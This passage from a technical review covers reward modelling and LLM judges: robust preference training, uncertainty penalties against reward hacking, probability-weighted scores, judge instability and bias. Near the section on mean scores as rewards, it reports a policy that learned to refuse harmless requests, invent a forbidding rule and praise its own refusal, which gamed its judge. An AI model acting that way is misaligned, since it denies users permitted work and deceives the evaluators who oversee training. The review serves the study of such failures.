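In six of the seven rows, the errors were also random by design, because the training score was drawn at random around the "true" midpoint. These errors have no pattern that a policy could exploit, and the variance reflects all of them. The runs show that the method can handle noise when training real language models, but they don't test it against a reward model that consistently overrates something. No people judged the results.

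*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to preferences instead of rewards. Nash learning, described in the previous section, treats the estimated preferences as exact. The robust version lets an adversary change them within a budget $\rho$, which limits the total KL divergence over all pairs, and trains the policy to do well against the worst change. Moving a 53 to 47 preference to an even split uses a KL divergence of about 0.002, while moving an 80 to 20 preference uses about 0.22. A small budget therefore stops the policy from relying on narrow majorities, which could easily be due to chance.

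Training involves a policy, an opponent, the adversary and a variable that enforces the budget. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm for finite lists of responses gets close to the best worst-case result. On 60 artificial prompts with three responses each, robust training closed 91% to 97% of the gap between NashMD (Nash learning without the adversary) and the best possible worst case when the test used the same budget as training. Policies trained with a budget of 0.4 were too cautious and did worse than NashMD on average when the preferences changed only slightly.

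A second test used 8,000 film-review prompts with eight continuations each, and three invented groups of raters who preferred detailed, short and balanced text respectively. The simulation varied the mix of the groups, and the robust policy beat NashMD in at least 77% of cases in every setting, though a narrow win counted as much as a wide one.

In the most realistic test, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to summarise Reddit posts from the preferences of PairRM, a small model that compares two texts. Three larger language models not used in training then compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The table shows how often each preferred the robust policy to NashMD.

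| Budget in training | DeepSeek-R1 (32B, distilled) | Gemma-4 31B | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the robust policy clearly won five comparisons and tied one. The results were weaker with a Bradley-Terry judge in training and Gemma-2-2B as a second policy. The robust policy won eight of those 12 comparisons, tied three and lost one. No budget was best for every judge, and a developer could not know in advance which judge resembles the eventual users.

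This is the hardest test here of whether caution carries over, because it uses real language-model policies and preferences they were not trained on. However, the judges are still language models. The robust policy wrote the longer summary in all four pairs that the paper prints as examples, so a shared bias toward longer summaries could explain some of its wins. The proof also doesn't cover these runs, because handling free text required approximating the algorithm by sampling.

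### The 93.6% reduction in grid worlds

The largest improvement reported for this kind of method comes from Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, who gives a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking. The experiment contains no language model. A simulated agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid with a goal and three traps, which pay a reward but count against the true objective. The agent learns five estimates of each action's value and chooses actions by the score

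$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean estimate, $\sigma_m$ the spread of the five estimates and $\sigma_h$ the spread of ratings from three simulated annotators. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the discount, so $\beta$ here is not the drift penalty. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learning agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, and the discounting agent visited them 274 times. Three cautious methods that did not use uncertainty visited them about as often as the standard agent. (A second table for the same grid size and the same number of episodes gives 141 and 10 visits, a similar reduction from very different totals.)

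On a smaller grid, Singha tested the parts of the method separately. The standard agent visited the trap 16.2 times, and estimating both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting by the spread of the value estimates alone reduced visits to 4, discounting by the spread among annotators alone reduced them to 9, and discounting by both reduced them to about 0. Most of the improvement came from letting uncertainty affect the agent's choices, and both kinds contributed.

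But the simulation makes the traps easy to find because its three annotators are designed to disagree about them: one gives stable ratings close to the true cost, another finds the traps moderately attractive, and the third rates them at random. Human raters who all like confident, well-formatted answers would agree even about a bad one. The discounting agent was also not especially good at the task. On the smaller grid its true return was −4.0, better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative. Neither the grid tests nor further tests on simulated walking robots involved language or human ratings.

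The formula would need changes to work with a language reward model, because dividing by uncertainty lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. A response with an uncertain score of −2 could move up to −1. The sign of a Bradley-Terry reward is also arbitrary. Subtracting a penalty, as the ensemble rules do, avoids this problem.

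## Taking only the most probable score from an LLM judge

Measuring a reward model's uncertainty usually takes extra training or computation. An LLM judge already computes a probability for every possible score before it writes one, so recording the spread of scores takes almost no extra computation. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable score.

### From token probabilities to a score

At each step, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. On a scale from 1 to 9, every score is one token, so a developer can read nine probabilities at the point where the judge gives its score. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of score $y$. Some probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, so the mean score divides by the total for the nine digits:

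$$s = \sum_{y=1}^{9} y\,\frac{q(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} q(k)}$$

G-Eval, a method for scoring generated text, was an early source of such probability-weighted scores. Yang Liu and colleagues published it in 2023, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses the same weighted sum.

Suppose a judge gives two responses these probabilities:

| Response | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mode | Mean |
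|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.40 |

Greedy decoding gives both responses a 7, so they tie, although the rest of the judge's probability leans towards 8 for A and 5 for B. If the judge instead sampled one score for each response from its distribution, A would win 57% of the time, B would win 9%, and they would tie 34%.

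The same loss occurs when a judge answers yes or no. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so the verdicts cannot rank the two responses. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore leaves the sampled verdict out of its main results and compares its own method with the judge's probability of "yes", summed over all the tokens that express it.

### How much the mean improves on the mode

The main comparison of the mean and the mode is *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The advantage is consistent, although these are far from 120 independent tests because they share four judges and two benchmarks.

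The advantage of using the mean of the judge's score distribution, rather than its most probable score, was clearest in pointwise scoring, where the judge scores each response separately and the higher score wins. Without written reasoning, switching to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. In both cases, this removed about a quarter of the errors.

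Ties account for most of this gap. With only a few possible scores, two responses often have the same mode, but their means almost never match exactly. If a tie counts as half a correct answer and a judge ties on 10% of pairs, using the mean to break nine in ten of those ties correctly raises accuracy by four percentage points. So the mean mostly helps with pairs that the mode leaves tied, and it seldom overturns a correct verdict. The mode would often work just as well for a developer who only needs to know whether a response scores at least 5.

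Wang and colleagues also tried risk-averse scores, which give extra weight to the low end of the distribution, and these often improved accuracy. Suppose one response gets a 6 for certain and another gets an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 2 with probability 0.3. The second has the higher mean, 6.2, but subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation lowers its score to 5.9, below the first. The cautious ensemble rules in the previous section work similarly. Caution may help here because many test pairs contain one response with a specific error, and a judge that only partly detects the error may put some probability on a low score.

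In pairwise judging, the judge sees both responses at once and picks the better one. With only two options, the mean and the most probable option always give the same winner, because both favor A exactly when A's probability is above one half. The probabilities become useful when the judge sees the pair twice, once in each order. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Picking a winner each time gives each response one vote. Averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65, so A wins. Averaging also cancels out a bias toward the first response if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

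In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, merging the two orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. The first figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the verdicts had left out much of the judge's information about the responses. By contrast, taking the mean improved GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy only slightly.

Using the mean instead of the most probable score also helped little in listwise ranking, where the judge ranks several responses together. Only the squared error improved. The mean of an accurate distribution has the lowest expected squared error of any single value, so this improvement isn't evidence that using the mean ordered the responses better.

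Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores computed from a judge's score distribution usually outperformed single decoded scores, though no score range was best for every judge and dataset. Their method combines the distributions of several judges, with weights set separately for each example. Across 16 test settings, its rank correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.039 higher than that of the strongest single local judge, and it outperformed that judge in 12 of them.

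### When the distribution is wrong

Any bias in the judge's probabilities also biases the mean. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, on a scale from 2 to 6, Llama models tended to answer 4 and Qwen2.5 models tended to answer 2. If a judge adds the same extra probability to a 4 for every response, all the means move towards 4. Their order stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink, and a fixed pass mark becomes unreliable. The paper's remedy, contrastive decoding, compares a larger and a smaller model from the same family so that their shared bias towards certain numbers largely cancels out. This brought the scores closer to human ratings.

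The weighted sum can fail on longer scales because it assumes that each score is a single token, and a model may write 85 as an 8 followed by a 5. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a check on a judge that scored coherence from 0 to 100. The judge's first token was almost always a single digit, so the weighted sum would have turned a score of 85 into 8. Every response would have fallen below the paper's coherence threshold, with no error message. The researchers used ordinary decoded scores instead and accepted that the judge mostly gave round numbers.

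A judge's distribution also does not necessarily match the spread of human opinion. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains judges to match the distribution of human ratings, which requires several ratings per item.

### What written reasoning does to the spread

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a score. Wang and colleagues found that this can sharply narrow the distribution over scores and often lowers accuracy. When most of the probability is on one score, the mean is close to the mode, so using the mean instead gains little.

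A judge that reasons before scoring can put nearly all the probability on one score even when another run might produce a different one. Suppose 60% of its possible chains of reasoning lead to a score of 8 for a response and 40% lead to a 4. Once the judge has written one chain, it may give the matching score a probability of 0.99. The token probabilities describe only how the judge would finish that chain, so they don't show the spread between chains. The judge's mean score over all chains is 6.4. A second response that always gets a 7 has a higher mean, but it loses to the first 60% of the time if the judge writes one chain for each.

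Reasoning does not narrow the distribution in every model. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested whether the spread over the final answer could flag mistakes in models that answer questions about images. It could not for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with an AUROC of 0.492, where 0.5 is chance, but it reached 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Uncertainty measured over the words of the reasoning did better in both models, at 0.647 and 0.759, so the reasoning still held some of the information lost from the final answer. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the same thing could happen in a judge.

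The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that OLMo2-32B agreed better with human annotations when it gave its score before its explanation, which also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. In image editing, *MT-EditFlow* (2026) found that its judge matched human judgments better when it reasoned before scoring, though its scores also varied more.

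Reasoning seems to help more clearly in models trained to do it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges built on Qwen3 models agreed with gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model that stood in for human raters. On pairwise comparisons, the original Qwen3-8B agreed with it 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with reasoning. After fine-tuning, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. Longer reasoning also helped in pointwise scoring, where judges trained to reason in about 43 tokens scored 79.9 out of 100 for agreement and those trained to use about 980 tokens scored 89.3.

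But the reference judge was also a reasoning model, and the reasoning judges had been fine-tuned on its chains of thought. The test therefore measures how well they imitate that model rather than how well they agree with people. The result also doesn't contradict the finding about spread, since a judge can become more accurate while its token probabilities become less informative.

### Estimating the distribution by sampling

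Some commercial interfaces hide token probabilities from developers, and *Auditing the Judge* describes one that reveals only the 20 highest. That is enough for a yes-or-no verdict but may leave out some scores on a longer scale. Asking the judge to state its confidence is an unreliable substitute. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025), the judge almost always reported high confidence.

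The alternative is to run the judge several times and count its verdicts. This also captures how much the verdict varies between chains of reasoning, which the token probabilities after a single chain don't show. But the estimate is rough. If 60% of a judge's chains favour A, the share among 12 samples has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Dadkhahi and colleagues use all the counts. Their judge compares two responses and can choose the first, the second or a tie. With $c_+$, $c_-$ and $c_0$ votes for these options out of $n$, they calculate one measure of the margin and one of the tendency to tie:

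$$m = \tfrac12\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

The probabilities of the three outcomes are then proportional to

$$\text{first: } e^{bm}, \qquad \text{second: } e^{-bm}, \qquad \text{tie: } e^{h + gt}$$

A small set of labelled pairs determines the constants $b$, $g$ and $h$. The method names a response the winner only if its probability is above one half, and otherwise calls a tie. This rule minimises the expected error when naming the worse response the winner counts twice as much as wrongly calling a tie.

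Suppose 12 runs give five votes for the first response, three for the second and four for a tie. A majority vote picks the first response. So does the formula with $b = 2$, $g = 0.5$ and $h = 0$, which gives that response a probability of 0.54. If the labelled pairs show that ties are more common and $h$ rises to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.47 and the verdict becomes a tie. The same votes can lead to different verdicts, depending on how readily this judge declares ties compared with the people it should match.

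With 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash per pair, the method was more accurate than majority voting on all eight tasks. The table shows five of them. The first is a translation task with human ratings, and the other four come from RewardBench 2.

| Task | Majority vote | Calibrated counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English translation | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 63.5% | 72.3% |
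| Precise instructions | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 63.0% | 72.3% |

On the factuality task, the accuracy of majority voting fell from 45.0% with four runs to 42.4% with 12. As with human panels, extra votes reduce accuracy when the most common verdict is wrong, for example because the judge calls too few ties. Two methods that weight each vote by the probability of its text scored even lower with 12 runs, at 39.9% and 41.1%. This fits the finding that the probabilities hold little information once the judge has written its reasoning.

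The calibrated method had an advantage, however, because it learned from 5% of each task's labels, while majority voting used none. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how often the answer key contains ties. Constants fitted to translation also usually transferred poorly to RewardBench 2, and vice versa. Small changes to the prompt moved Gemini's tie rate between 12.4% and 37.6%, so a developer would probably have to repeat the calibration after rewording the instructions. Still, calibration needs few labels, since most of the benefit came from the first 60 to 80.

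On the translation task, Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with eight human raters. They left out one rater at a time and used the majority of the others as the reference. The judge beat four of the eight raters with two runs and seven with 12 runs.

### Probability-weighted scores as rewards

A common way to get training rewards from an LLM judge is to give it a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the weighted share marked true. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes how this reward uses the judge's sampled verdict but not the verdict's probability. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria. The judge gives one response probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 of meeting them, and gives another 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52. Taking the most probable verdicts gives both responses a reward of 1, even though their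 average probabilities are 0.80 and 0.56.

Such ties matter in GRPO, the group-based training method described in the previous section, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all have the same reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a judge's score is only part of the reward, giving every response in a group the same score does not affect their ranking.

Breaking every tie has a drawback, though, because GRPO rescales each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If half of the responses in a group have a mean score of 7.01 and the other half 6.99, they get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 9 and 5. When the 0.02 difference is noise, a tie would have been a better training signal.

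Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the judge's scale affects training. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, and compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings led to a better policy in seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Ratings also produced fewer ties between responses in all eight training settings.

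gpt-oss-20b's individual judgments were less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts, so a finer reward can apparently help training even when more of the judgments behind it are wrong. But many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain with gpt-oss-20b was from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The experiment used the ratings that the judge wrote, so it shows the benefit of a finer scale but doesn't test using the mean of the judge's distribution.

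The same study varied whether the judge gave its verdict before or after its explanation. Giving the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was largest with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, where one policy's score on held-out science questions rose from 0.302 to 0.346. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

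In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on probabilities. They first compared three ways to get a judgment from the same Qwen3 model: its written verdict, its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and a probe. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal representation to predict whether the response meets the criterion. The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's labels on science questions, measured by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect.

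| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Xie and colleagues calculated the middle column by turning the probabilities back into verdicts, taking whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable, so it is not evidence for keeping the spread. The improvement over written verdicts probably comes from getting an answer more reliably, since a written verdict that their program could not read counted as invalid. The probe was also trained on GPT-4o's labels, which served as the answer key.

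Using the 1.7B probe's probability as the reward raised a policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Using the 8B model's written verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. So a small judge that outputs a probability can train a good policy with relatively little judging time. But the two judges differed in size, training and method, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the probability.

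A judge's probabilities can also serve as soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used them this way, and whether they improved the policy depended on the loss, as described in the section on majority voting.

For image editing, *Uniworld-V2* (2025) used the judge's mean score on a scale from 0 to 5, without written reasoning, as the training reward. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on mean scores, from 0 to 9, using the Qwen3 judges described above. They wanted a reward that better separated similar responses, but they did not train matching policies on the most probable score for comparison.

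The mean score did not prevent reward hacking. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but this also reflected reward hacking. One Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A mean score of 9 is possible only if the judge puts all its probability on 9, so by then no other summary of the distribution could have shown any uncertainty.

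## Repeated verdicts, judge bias and the labels used to check judges

A judge that puts all its probability on one verdict can still be wrong, so developers need other ways to tell how much to trust it. They usually rerun the judge to see whether the verdict changes, or compare its verdicts with human labels. Rerunning measures consistency, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake. Human labels can expose such mistakes if the labels record what people think.

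### Verdicts that change at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same prompt should always produce the same verdict, but on commercial servers it often doesn't. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on what else the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and one changed word early in an explanation can lead to a different verdict. Ayyagari (2026) lists this among several likely causes in *Pinned and Still Unstable* but could not test them from outside the servers.

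Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. The judges compared stored answers from ten models with a baseline model's answers, on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts. If seven runs favour A and three favour B, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 47%.

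| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate on Arena-Hard items that ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% |

Gemini's 4.94% flip rate is an average over many stable comparisons and a few unstable ones. Its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of these were probably close calls, though an ambiguous prompt could have the same effect. The last column is high partly because of how it is calculated, since a single dissenting run out of ten already gives an item a flip rate of 20%. The judges differ mainly in how often their verdict on a comparison changes at all. Haiku's verdicts may be stable partly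 because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, which returns a stored reply to a repeated request.

### What the flips do to a leaderboard

Most of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. For every judge, the same model came first in all ten runs, and no model switched between beating and losing to the baseline overall. With Gemini, the top three and the top five also contained the same models in every run. The order was less stable with the Sonnet judges. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

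A rough calculation shows why the averages are steadier than the individual verdicts. If every verdict is a win or a loss, the variance of a verdict between runs is half the flip rate, or about 0.025 for Gemini on Arena-Hard. Over 500 prompts, a model's win rate would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If each run used a different sample of 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

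Ayyagari checked this by resampling both the prompts and the runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdicts could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, and removing the judge's randomness did not change that number. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, that randomness never added more than one such pair.

Changing the judge altered the rankings more than re-running it. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari tested 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight in every run of every judge. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, which could reflect a preference for its own style of answer. However, a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the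 judges may have treated unfinished answers differently.

### Lower temperatures and majority votes

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much of the variation comes from the temperature setting. Two older OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. The flip rate here is the share of runs that went against the majority, so a 7 to 3 split counts as 30%, not 47%, which is the chance that two of those runs disagree.

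| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The first column comes from 50 runs per pair and the second from ten. The smaller sample exaggerates the fall slightly, because an evenly split judge would show an average flip rate of 44% over 50 runs and 38% over ten. Yagubyan also varied the order of the two answers between the runs at temperature 1, so some of the flips may come from a preference for one position.

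At temperature 1, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. For the 15 most unstable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs. Because the 50-run majority comes from the judge itself, these figures show only how many runs it takes to find the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared repeated verdicts with human labels. Three open-weight judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

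| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off sampling removes the variation but not the errors behind it, because the judge still follows a single chain of reasoning. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the losses, 0.2 to 0.7 points, are no larger than the normal variation between single runs. The gains from voting are clearer, at 1.2 to 2.5 points, although extra votes lowered accuracy on Dadkhahi and colleagues' factuality task.

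The gains are also small compared with what independent errors would allow. If Qwen3 had a 79.4% chance of judging each summary correctly, and its errors were independent across runs, a majority vote of three runs would be right about 89% of the time. The actual majority vote was right only 80.6% of the time, so the runs must have shared most of their mistakes.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

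Let $t$ be the correct score for an item, and let a judge's score in one run be $t + b + e$. The bias $b$ is the same in every run, while $e$ is random, with a mean of zero and a variance of $v$. If the runs are independent, the average of $n$ runs misses the correct score by $b + \bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average random error. Squaring gives $b^2 + 2b\bar e + \bar e^2$. The middle term averages to zero and the last to $v/n$, so

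$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. A 95% confidence interval from the runs has a half-width of about $1.96\sqrt{v/n}$, which does not include $b$. With enough runs, the interval can therefore become arbitrarily narrow around the wrong value.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides realistic numbers for this formula. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The variance between runs was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points.

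Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." If an essay has a human score of 600 and Sonnet 4.6 scores it with its average bias of −189, the average of ten runs will be close to 411, with an interval of about 27 points on either side. After 100 runs, the interval shrinks to about 8 points on either side, still far from 600.

A judge's bias also varies from essay to essay. The table gives estimates of this variation for the harshest judge and for the judge whose average was closest to the human scores. Each estimate is the square of the overall error Sunkavalli reports for that judge, minus the squared average bias and the run-to-run variance.

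| Part of the mean squared error, averaging three runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias, squared | 35,700 | 500 |
| Variation in bias between essays | 22,700 | 26,100 |
| Run-to-run variance, divided by three | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 59,000 | 27,200 |

The middle row includes errors in the human scores, and the run-to-run variance is an average over all twelve judges. Even so, randomness between runs makes up only about 1% of Sonnet's error and 2% of Nova's. With 100 runs instead of three, Sonnet's typical error would fall from 243 points to about 242. Nova's scores are right on average, but its errors on individual essays are about as large as Sonnet's would be if Sonnet's average bias were removed.

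Lowering the temperature didn't remove the bias either. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 for the main runs and repeated some at zero. The lower temperature removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge, but moved average scores by at most nine points.

The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may not be an ideal standard. In a second set of essays, in English, two trained raters scored each essay. The raters differed in average harshness by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. On three of the four essay tasks, the two raters' scores were also closer to each other than the best judge's scores were to the human scores.

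### When bias matters

A constant bias doesn't change the order of the essays, so a developer who only needs a ranking from one judge can ignore it. Correlation with human scores doesn't reveal this bias. All twelve of Sunkavalli's judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the 219-point spread in their averages.

With a pass mark of 600, however, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the Nova Lite judge's scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points, so a developer who updated the judge between two evaluations could mistake the change for a fall in quality.

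Using several judges helps only if their biases point in different directions. Eleven of the twelve gave lower scores than humans did, so their combined average would still be 88 points too low. Shared errors limit ensembles of reward models in the same way. A small set of human scores can correct much of a constant bias, as a later section explains.

Other biases depend on how the developer presents the responses. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. Qwen3-8B had the highest test-retest reliability, a measure of agreement between runs, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias. The first response's win rate was 0.192 away from one half, even though every pair appeared in both orders. If the judge never called a tie, it favoured one position 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had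 a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Developers can detect this bias by swapping the two responses, but not by repeating the same prompt.

The wording of the instructions has similar effects. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict over 20 runs changed in five of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the answers were close in quality.

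The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge). But Ayyagari gives an example where length may have decided the result. On AlpacaEval 2, three judges consistently ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. On prompts where a model's answer was about as long as the baseline's, the judges Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus. Re-running the three judges would have made their original ranking look even more certain.

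### What a single human label leaves out

Measuring bias requires human labels, and many studies use one per item. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges on eight tasks, such as detecting illegal advice or text that could harm a brand. They report that the best judges agree closely with human assessments, but one person wrote all 534 labels, so a high score shows that a judge agrees with that person. Most people would probably label illegal advice the same way, but they are more likely to disagree about what could harm a brand, and the data can't show how often.

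How a study handles ties can also change the result. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but that its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. They attribute gaps of this size to chance agreement, but if the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, 84.9% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap is probably because the 84.9% excludes every pair that people called a tie. On the same assumption, a kappa of 0.511 with ties included would correspond to about 67% agreement. The judge is good at matching clear human preferences but much worse at recognising ties.

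Guerdan and colleagues examined a deeper problem with these labels in a 2025 paper originally titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Most rating tasks use forced choice, so a rater who thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable descriptions of a comment must still pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which lists every option the rater finds reasonable. Chua and colleagues' study of Malaysian raters, described earlier, similarly let people accept several responses.

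The framework describes how response sets turn into forced choices. Let $\theta$ list the share of raters who would give each response set after careful thought. Then the shares choosing each option are

$$o = F\,E\,\theta$$

The matrix $E$ contains the chances that a rater reports a different response set by mistake, and $F$ contains the chances that a rater with a given response set picks each option. The framework assumes that these chances are the same for every rater.

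Problems arise when people and judges have different habits for choosing between options they find equally reasonable. The table gives an invented example in which one comment is rated without mistakes. The judges' percentages come from repeated runs.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Picks "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
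| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 66% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

In this example, raters who find both answers reasonable pick "toxic" 25% of the time, but judge A picks it 90% of the time. Judge A matches the raters exactly on which answers are reasonable, yet it looks wrong under forced choice, while judge B looks perfect. Suppose a website hides any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. The figure for the raters is 70%, so the site should hide this comment. Judge A also gives 70%, but judge B gives 40% and would leave the comment up.

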